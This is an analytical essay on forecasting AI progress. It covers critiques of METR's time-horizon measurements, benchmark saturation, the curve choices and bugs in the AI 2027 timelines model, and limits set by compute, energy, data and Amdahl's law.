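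Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item response theory, a family of methods that can score school exams by estimating each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the AI systems are the pupils and the tasks are the questions, so a task that only the strongest systems solve must be hard for AI, however long it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian then compared each task's difficulty with how long it takes people, using a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line.

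The difficulty of a task for these systems rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

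The new curve also predicted better. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back about a fifth of the task families, fitted their models to the rest and scored the predictions on those held back. Both of their models did better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures, including the Brier score. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most systems taken individually, the difference was too uncertain to establish. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

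The flat stretch, where difficulty barely rises with task length, therefore matters mainly for the history of the chart. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, falls within it, so some of the apparent progress of the next few models took little improvement in ability. This gives no reason to think that current horizons are inflated. But it does show that difficulty doesn't always rise steadily with task length, and METR's suite contained no tasks longer than about 30 hours. If difficulty were flat between one day and one week, a small improvement in ability would raise the horizon sharply. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, progress would appear to stall even if systems were improving as fast as before.

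Nguyen and Fithian also found some support for METR's chart. They plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and rescaled it to fit the chart. The points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR may have been measuring general ability at software tasks quite well, but in slightly wrong units. Its chart is still good enough for ranking systems or following their progress, but less helpful to a forecaster whose milestone is a task of a particular length.

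Their tests cover only part of construct validity. They list five questions to ask of any measure like this one, and assume favourable answers to three: that the tasks represent real work, that one number per system is enough, and that human time has a consistent meaning and METR measured it well.

### Why the slope is sturdier than the points

The human timings may be unreliable. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper*, by someone who had contributed a task, reports that METR's data listed the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

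*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November 2026 by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, examined how much such errors could affect the trend. METR treats each human time as exact. The reanalysis allowed for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts that METR leaves out, and the tasks with no successful human attempt. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

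The horizons moved much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because someone giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR's published horizons may therefore be too low because they leave out those attempts.

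The logarithmic scale explains why the two results differ. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the whole line moves up or down without tilting. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, the error would change the date at which the line crosses a given threshold by about five months:

log2(2.3) × 4 months = 1.2 × 4 ≈ 4.8 months

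Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler describes one that the public data cannot rule out. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. A colleague of Kwa's worried that, because most of the longer tasks have estimated times, a consistent mistake in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

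Overestimating the times for the longest tasks distorts a short trend more than a long one. Suppose horizons appear to rise from 1 minute to 1,024 minutes in 60 months, or ten doublings averaging six months each. If the times used for the longest tasks are double the true times, the last horizon is really 512 minutes. There were then only nine doublings, and the doubling time rises 11%, to 6.7 months. Now suppose a forecaster uses only the last 16 months, when the horizon appears to rise from 64 to 1,024 minutes. The same correction reduces four doublings to three, and the doubling time rises by a third, from 4 months to 5.3. For this reason, the long-run trend, which Kwa gave as one doubling every six to seven months, is more reliable than the faster recent one.

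Even a robust slope applies only to METR's kind of task, and reanalysing the same 228 tasks cannot show whether they resemble real work. METR has found similar trends on other benchmarks, but these may not be independent support. A critic replying to comments on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, argued that those benchmarks share the same faults: many of their human completion times are guesses, the tasks are similarly artificial, and AI companies train hard for all of them. The training seems the most troubling of these faults because it would affect the slope directly.

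### Saturated tests and changed tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that the problem exists at both ends, since a bad system and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good one and an excellent one both score 100%. A benchmark can compare systems only while their scores are in between, and AI improves so quickly that this period is short. A forecaster who sees scores level off at 97% may conclude that progress has slowed, when the test just has too few unsolved questions left to show further improvement.

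Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR can only measure them with the tasks it has. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the total from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Within weeks, these were too few for a precise estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Where the estimate falls in that range depends on whether the model succeeds at a handful of long tasks.

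The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, this is more than 14 months of progress. A single new point near the top of the chart therefore cannot show whether AI is ahead of the trend or behind it, although commentators often treat each new release as if it could.

The remedy for saturation is a harder test, but its scores may not be on the same scale as the old one's. METR acknowledged that changing its pool of tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the old and new versions using the seven systems that had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). It would have been 1 if the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor.

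A slope of 1.206 means that one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. The same systems, released on the same dates, then seem to improve faster:

Doubling time on the old version: 7 months

Doubling time on the new version: 7 / 1.206 = 5.8 months

A forecaster who joins early points from the old version to late points from the new one could mistake a change of test for an acceleration. METR avoids most of this by recalculating earlier systems' results on the new tasks. Seven systems is also a very small sample. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems, if the data were equally noisy.

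Comparisons of percentage scores can depend on the scale used. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 using the raw percentages, but 0.98 using the logarithm of the odds. An analyst could therefore use the same scores to report that the harder test widens the differences between systems or that it leaves them almost unchanged. The two tests also differ in content and in the number of answer options, so neither slope shows that they measure the same ability.

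Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found too little public data for the calculation. A forecast that ties ability to computing power needs systems for which both are known. Of 62 systems in the audit, which ends on 12 August 2026, 43 had an estimate of training compute, 26 had a METR horizon, and only seven had both. Companies with closed models often keep their computing power secret, while none of the 35 models with downloadable weights had a METR horizon. The gaps are therefore not random, and a trend through those seven systems may not hold for the rest.

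Most of the record also comes from one source, since METR's programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73.2%). Costa calculates that the results are about as diverse as if they came from 1.85 equally sized sources. Because the 52 results share one set of tasks and one way of fitting curves, they can all be wrong in the same direction, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 separate studies.

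Costa worked alone and selected the systems, partly to suit the forecast he had planned to make. A different selection would give different percentages, and an audit built around time horizons was bound to draw heavily on METR. The count of seven is harder to attribute to his selection, because any forecaster trying to relate computing power to time horizons would lack the same data.

Forecasters can get around both saturation and version changes by combining many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues place many tests on one scale by using systems that took several of them, much as a teacher could compare two exams if some pupils sat both. The resulting index can track progress for much longer than any single benchmark. But its units have no everyday meaning. Nobody knows what a ten-point rise would let a company do, so a forecaster who uses the index still has to find a threshold.

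### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence about how far AI can speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

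Growth on the checkable tasks has continued. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Less than a year earlier, the best horizon was about five hours. Progress on this kind of task has been fast, even allowing for any plausible error in the human timings.

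The change in doubling time from 4 months to 3.6 does not, on its own, justify reporting a further acceleration. It is a change of 10%, about the size of the largest shifts in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, and METR changed the tasks at the same time. The change looks more important when expressed per year, because horizons would grow tenfold instead of eightfold.

METR also tested models on work that requires judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a frequent critic of AI hype, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results.

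These results support the worry that a long time horizon on checkable software tasks does not extend to the rest of research. The same generation of models can have a week-long horizon and fail completely at designing useful tests. Forecasting when AI will run a research programme requires predicting both abilities, and the time horizon is direct evidence about only the first.

Sceptics can misread the judgment tests too. A count of zero useful designs has the problem that Ho and colleagues describe at the low end of a benchmark, where a bad system and a terrible one get the same score. It shows that current models fall short of METR's standard, but not by how much or how quickly they are approaching it. If the staff ranked each AI design against designs by new and experienced researchers, they could detect improvement long before a model produced a design that METR wanted to use.

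## Extending a trend with the wrong curve

A forecaster who has chosen an indicator must then fit a curve to its past values and extend it. Several curves usually fit the past about equally well but give dates that are years apart. The error is to pick one of these curves and report its date as if it followed from the data.

Most AI forecasts use one of four shapes. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, and exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. An S-shaped curve starts out like an exponential but levels off at a ceiling. The table shows how a 15-minute time horizon grows under each shape. All four curves roughly double that horizon in the first 4.5 months, and the S-shaped curve has a ceiling of 10 hours.

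| Months from start | Linear | S-shaped | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35 minutes | 36 minutes | 38 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 12 | 55 minutes | 84 minutes | 95 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 24 | 1.6 hours | 5.1 hours | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 2.3 hours | 8.7 hours | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 2.8 hours | 9.6 hours | 256 hours | Infinite |

After six months, the highest figure is about 10% above the lowest, a gap far too small to detect with a single METR result. After three years, the figures range from about two hours to about five years of full-time work.

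A longer record rules out a straight line for time horizons, which rose from seconds for GPT-3, released in 2020, to hours by the end of 2025. But whether growth is linear also depends on the unit. The index that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks rises in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. By their conversion, each 0.55-unit increase multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so the same progress is linear on their scale and exponential on METR's. Extending their line for three years gives a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

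Ceilings are the hardest feature of a curve to detect in advance. In the table, the S-shaped curve is only 4% below the exponential after six months, and six months of data isn't enough to tell whether the ceiling is 10 hours or 10,000.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-documented case is the model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The model forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

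The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. It starts from 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between seven months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024. Of the two forecasters, Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, and Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough.

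For the curve, Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". They gave no equation, but one follows from that sentence. Write T0 for the first doubling time and α for the reduction, here 0.1. The doublings then take T0, T0(1−α), T0(1−α)² and so on, and the time needed for n of them is the sum of a geometric series:

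t = T0 · (1 − (1−α)^n) / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1−α)

The horizon after n doublings is H0 · 2^n, where H0 is the starting value, so:

H(t) = H0 · (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1−α))

With these values the exponent is about −6.58. After 24 months the bracket is 0.467 and the horizon is 38 hours. After 36 months the bracket is 0.2 and the horizon is 9,900 hours. These are the figures in the table's last column.

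If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and infinitely many of them fit into 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028. The 45 months is T0/α, where T0 is the length of the first doubling and α is the fraction by which each doubling shortens, so the date is the same for any starting horizon H0.

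The threshold hardly matters either. At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's threshold is 250 hours and Lifland's is 20,000. Leaving out every other part of the model, the waiting times are:

Exponential: 45 months to 250 hours, 73 months to 20,000 hours

Superexponential: 29 months to 250 hours, 37 months to 20,000 hours

An eightyfold difference in the threshold moves the forecast date by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by only about eight months on the superexponential curve. Anyone who accepts the superexponential curve will therefore get an early date almost regardless of the threshold.

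The full model also allows time for the system to become cheap and fast enough, and it assumes that progress speeds up as AI begins to help with AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic each ran it many times with randomly drawn values, and both got a median of 2027. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's write-up of the successor model, reports that with Lifland's median values, the old model's date moves from January 2027 under superexponential growth to September 2028 under exponential growth.

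In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland explained that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when the team began writing. The timelines forecast came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning, so the scenario's date did not come from the model. Moving the scenario by a year would also have meant a lot of rewriting. Explaining a judgment after making it is legitimate, but the model is then weaker support for the date than a reader of the website would probably assume.

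### What titotal found in the code

The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. Among other things, titotal objected that the simulations varied many parameters but kept α at exactly 10% in every superexponential run, with no reason given for that number. α is one of the most influential parameters in the model. At 5% the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and at 15% after 30 months. Lifland had added uncertainty about α to an updated version of the model by the time the critique appeared.

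The starting horizon was also fixed, and a Reddit user showed how little it mattered by lowering it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. This happens because, on the superexponential curve, a system that starts at 15 nanoseconds reaches Jurkovic's threshold only 15 months later than one that starts at 15 minutes, even though it needs about 36 more doublings. titotal accepted that a formula can be a useful approximation over a short period even if it eventually breaks down, but wanted strong evidence for one this odd.

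Some of the evidence offered for superexponential growth was poor. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that growth looked more superexponential because companies now release models sooner after training them, but the shorter delay points towards slower growth. If an old model was released seven months after training and a new one after one month, the developer took six months longer to get from one to the other than the gap between their release dates. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

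titotal also ran the model backwards, which turned out to be the most productive test. The model multiplies the speed of research by a factor that rises as AI improves. Run back to 2022, it implied that AI progress had since become 66% faster because of AI's help. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up the algorithmic part of progress by 3% to 30%. The factor for 2022 was below 1, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down.

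The RE-Bench part of the forecast shows how hard it is to estimate a ceiling. RE-Bench is a METR benchmark of AI research engineering, and Lifland and Jurkovic wanted to forecast when a system would score 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. They fitted an S-shaped curve with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve had already almost levelled off. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach 1.5. Neither result is a sensible forecast, but they show that the predicted date depended on the assumed ceiling. The simulations did not use the fitted curve directly, because each forecaster had entered a personal estimate of the date.

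The *AI 2027* website showed METR's data with a rising curve through it, and Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander shared versions of the graph when new AI models seemed to fit. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the forecasting model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the forecasting model and was only meant to give a rough sense of it. The graph showed readers only one curve, even though the weights of 45% and 45% reflected doubt about the curve.

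### The authors' reply

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges that a bug caused the strange result for 2022. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code multiplied the speed of research by 3.06, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this alone moved the median forecast nine months later. Together, the corrections from titotal, another critic named Peter Johnson, and the group itself moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

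While checking the graph, they found another bug. They had meant each doubling of the time horizon to get 15% easier, but the code made each doubling of its *logarithm* 15% easier. The resulting curve rose faster through 2025 than the model's actual path, then reached a similar point by early 2027. They apologised, but argued that the error had made their case look weaker, since new results would have looked better against the model's lower path. They are right about the speed of progress in 2025, but that does not excuse presenting the curve without saying where it came from.

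AI Futures Project kept its assumption of superexponential growth. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point if such an AI is ever to arrive. titotal had found infinite horizons absurd, since a person given an enormous number of years could accomplish a great deal. This disagreement is largely about definitions. AI Futures Project measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI has an infinite horizon if it can do whatever people can do at a high enough success rate.

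They also argued that long projects depend heavily on a few general skills, such as planning, breaking a task into parts and noticing mistakes, so a system that improves at them improves at many long tasks at once. Going from a thousand-year horizon to two thousand years might therefore take less progress than going from one minute to two.

Both arguments seem reasonable, but neither shows that growth was already superexponential at 15 minutes or that 10% is the right reduction. To test his intuitions, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be, then calculated the reduction his answers implied. He got about 7% per doubling when comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 30% when comparing tasks of weeks with tasks of years. He concluded that the formula was too aggressive for short horizons relative to long ones, but kept it because he had found nothing better that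 was equally simple. With a 7% reduction instead of 10%, the formula gives about 640 hours after 36 months instead of 9,900.

They replied that anyone who lowers the starting value should also lengthen the first doubling time. If doublings get easier as systems improve, they should be much harder from a 15-nanosecond horizon than from a 15-minute one. This answers the nanosecond test, since under their rule starting at 15 nanoseconds would delay everything by about 160 years. It does not help with choosing α, which, together with the doubling time, still determines when the horizon becomes infinite.

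More broadly, titotal and AI Futures Project disagreed about whether to publish such models at all. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on a model that has neither strong theory nor a good fit to past data, and advised making plans that would work even under extreme uncertainty. AI Futures Project answered that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". A person deciding whether to spend years at law school has to assume something about when AI could do legal work, and refusing to give a number usually means assuming it is far off.

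The episode supports both explicit models and judgment. The code was public, so strangers could find a mistake that had shifted the forecast by nine months, which they couldn't have done with an unaided guess. But Lifland had also used his judgment to move the more complex method's result from December 2028 to 2030, because he suspected unknown mistakes, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate. A model with visible assumptions is still worth having, as long as readers know which assumptions came from data and which the authors guessed.

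### What the data leave open

Curves that fit the same data almost equally well can give very different forecasts. titotal fitted the superexponential formula and another accelerating curve, each with three parameters, to METR's data. The difference in fit was negligible, but by 2030 one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a time horizon of a few months.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss compared four curves more formally, using each system's results on each task. A steady exponential, two accelerating curves and a curve with a ceiling all fitted about equally well. The exponential reached a one-month horizon, at 50% success, in September 2028 on average, and the accelerating curves in November 2027 and January 2028. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates were July 2032 for the exponential and December 2029 and June 2030 for the accelerating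 curves. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached either threshold.

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The Bayesian analysis started with a range of plausible dates for the data to narrow, but the range barely changed, so the data held almost no information about when, or whether, horizons become infinite. The data did count against growth already slowing, since the most flexible curve gave that possibility no support.

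Past data can also fit a curve for reasons that will not last. Progress on METR's tasks sped up after 2024, which could be the start of superexponential growth. Kokotajlo leaned against that reading in the AI Futures Project write-up of December 2025. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some where he had no reason to expect superexponential growth, and companies had started spending much more on reinforcement learning. Companies could not keep increasing that spending at the same rate, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was about 3.6 months.

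The successor model treats AI research more carefully, but its forecast still depends on the same choice. Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), counted 33 parameters in it. One of them, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets, much as α did in the old model. Changing this parameter alone can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate it precisely, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

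Kwa's own model has eight parameters and uses no time horizons. Its central quantity is the share of AI research that AI can do, which follows an S-shaped curve as systems improve, approaching 100% but never reaching it. In the successor model, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% and full automation eventually arrives. Kwa called that figure somewhat arbitrary.

Kwa made deliberately cautious assumptions, left out superexponential growth, and still got a median of 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. The inputs were educated guesses and the project took about 15 hours, so the exact year deserves little weight. But the result suggests that a model can forecast this level of automation by the early 2030s without a superexponential curve, whereas the early dates in the 2025 model depended heavily on one.

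Disagreement over superexponential growth was also one of the "huge weaknesses" that led Lifland and colleagues to look beyond time horizons in August 2026. Of their two new indicators, they prefer the speedup that AI gives to programmers. In a simplified version of that forecast, Kokotajlo put the speedup at 2, meaning that programmers worked twice as fast as they would without AI. He assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and that full coding automation corresponds to a speedup of 20:

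log2(19 / 1) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The threshold is easier to reason about than a time horizon, but the measurements are worse. Much of the evidence for the growth rate comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup. The authors found it encouraging that extrapolations from speedup, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. But they chose the inputs for all three, and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously steering towards their existing views.

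### The forecast against events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened and estimated that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. An update in July raised this to about 75%, and the fuller review in August gave 70% to 90%. The February figure also depended on the method of averaging. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

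OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The estimated speedup of AI research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, which was taken from simulations that matched the scenario's dates. It was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the misdrawn curve on the website. A reader who used the website's graph instead of the model's code would therefore conclude that progress was a third slower than forecast, rather than almost exactly as forecast.

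The figure of 1.04 is a real success, but it is very weak evidence for superexponential growth. At the end of 2025, nine months after the start, the plain exponential gives 60 minutes and the superexponential formula gives 65. Almost any model that started at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months would have done well. The choice of doubling time deserves credit, because the seven-month trend that METR had highlighted would have given only 37 minutes. Cotra describes the same problem in 2026, when the long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By November the best systems were finishing tasks that take people about a week.

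Even a small change in the start date can alter the estimated doubling time. AI Futures Project noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. That implies a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, or about five counting from the model's publication on 1 April (AI Futures Project wrote four, apparently because it miscounted a month).

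At least one version of the 2025 model forecast progress too early. titotal calculated that, with Jurkovic's median values and the bug still in place, the superexponential curve reached the six-week threshold in mid-2026, but no system had an 80% horizon near six weeks by then.

More recent data have not settled the choice of curve. With the original values, the superexponential formula gives 5.6 doublings in the 20 months to November 2026, or one every 3.6 months on average. This matches the doubling time METR reported that month, although METR may have calculated it over a different period or at a different success rate. A plain exponential that doubles every 3.6 months matches it equally well, but after 36 months that exponential gives 256 hours and the superexponential formula gives 9,900.

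A weakly justified model can come close for a year because its early forecasts depend mostly on its least controversial part. The close result should raise confidence in the 4.5-month doubling time, but hardly at all in the 10% reduction. Using the pace of progress to project new dates raises a similar problem. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, at a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

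Measurements should soon make the original curves easier to tell apart. The superexponential formula gives an 80% horizon about four times as long as the plain exponential in March 2027, and about 150 times as long in March 2028. But the tasks needed to measure such horizons take people weeks or years, and METR has to build them and pay people to attempt them. In the AI Futures Project write-up, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have largely given up on measuring time horizons by 2027.

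## Ignoring bottlenecks, or assuming them

A curve fitted to past scores doesn't show what produced them. Companies raised the scores by buying chips, hiring researchers and running experiments, and the curve will continue only if they can keep doing more of this or find something else that works as well. Some forecasters extend a trend without asking whether its inputs can keep growing. Others claim there is a bottleneck (an input or step that limits the whole process however fast the other parts improve) without showing when it will start to limit progress or whether developers can replace the scarce input.

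### How fast the inputs are growing

Chips are the best-measured input. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Forecasters often assume that multiplying computing power by a given factor always adds the same amount to ability. A year's progress is then proportional to the logarithm of that year's growth:

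At sixfold growth: ln 6 = 1.79

At 2.5-fold growth: ln 2.5 = 0.92

If this input were all that mattered, AI progress would have slowed by about half.

World chip sales are an imperfect guide to how much computing power the leading AI companies have. Epoch AI points out that others hold most AI computing power, so Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to increase theirs faster than the world total by taking a larger share. That can't continue once they hold most of it, which Epoch AI thinks could happen within a few years. Their growth would then depend on how many chips the world can make.

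Money would limit that too. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and if it doubled every year it would reach $8 trillion after three, about a quarter of the American economy. So far revenue has helped to pay for the expansion. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises. This can happen even if neither company accelerates. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second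 and 6.7-fold in the third.

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projected 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, taking into account constraints such as delays in grid connections. Computing capacity that grew 2.5-fold a year would grow nearly a hundredfold in five years. Even if AI's electricity use grew fivefold over the same period, each unit of electricity would have to support about 20 times as much computing. Unless chips improve that much, either the growth of computing will slow before 2030 or power supplies will grow faster than the agency expects.

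Forecasters have already postponed one predicted date for running out of training data. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI expected developers to exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 version of their paper, *Will we run out of data?*, they gave a range of 2026 to 2032 for all public human text, partly because filtered web pages had worked well and models could learn from the same text several times. Developers now also pay for synthetic data, which models generate. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that for most tasks developers can already supply as much training data as a person sees in a lifetime. If so, the bottleneck is the lack of an algorithm that learns from data as efficiently as a brain does.

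### Why progress sped up anyway

Measured progress sped up rather than slowing by half. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous analyst nostalgebraist observes that the slope of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. Companies were then introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Better algorithms are part of the explanation. A method that reaches the same ability with half the computing power has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. But nobody knows precisely how much algorithms have contributed. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten, and that much of the gain may come from better data. Some algorithmic changes also help more in larger training runs, so they would not fully make up for a shortage of chips.

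Reinforcement learning was another source of progress, and it could grow unusually fast because it started small. Suppose a company uses 1% of its training computing power for reinforcement learning, and increases that amount tenfold a year while the total triples. The share rises to 3%, then 11%, then 37%, and in the fourth year it would have to exceed 100%. For three years, progress can be much faster than growth in the total supply of chips would allow. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing power. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, used this reasoning to forecast that time horizons, then growing about tenfold a year, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo had used much the same reasoning in December 2025.

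Developers can also use more computing power when running a model, by letting it think for longer or try several approaches. Erdil credits this with an abrupt improvement in mathematics. The supply of this kind of computing has grown faster than chip sales, largely because newer chips suit it better. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Epoch AI estimated the growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents up to mid-2026.

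A forecaster in 2023 who correctly expected growth in chip sales to fall by more than half, and concluded that AI progress would slow as a result, would have been wrong about AI. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking increased how much ability a company could get from its computing power. But both still run on chips, so they may only have postponed the effect of a shortage.

### Amdahl's law

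Researchers' time and experiments matter most when AI itself speeds up AI research. The usual starting point is a rule named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that speeding up part of a job is worth only as much as the rest of the job allows:

S = 1 / ((1−p) + p/s)

S is the speedup of the whole job, p is the share of the original time spent on the part being sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If 90% of a 100-hour project becomes ten times faster, those 90 hours shrink to 9 and the other 10 stay the same. The project then takes 19 hours, which makes it 5.3 times faster. Even if the 90 hours shrank to nothing, the other 10 would remain, so the project cannot become more than ten times faster.

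Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Concluding that its research was going eight times as fast would ignore the bottleneck created by work other than coding. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.8, and no further improvement in coding could raise it above 2.

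But the law assumes that a project always needs the same amount of each kind of work, and researchers can change the mix. Someone who used to think hard about which of ten designs to test can now have an AI write code for all ten. Kwa (2026) shows that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output bears on this assumption. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and each had taken half the time, code output could at most have doubled. Either researchers substituted code for other work, or much of the new code is of little use.

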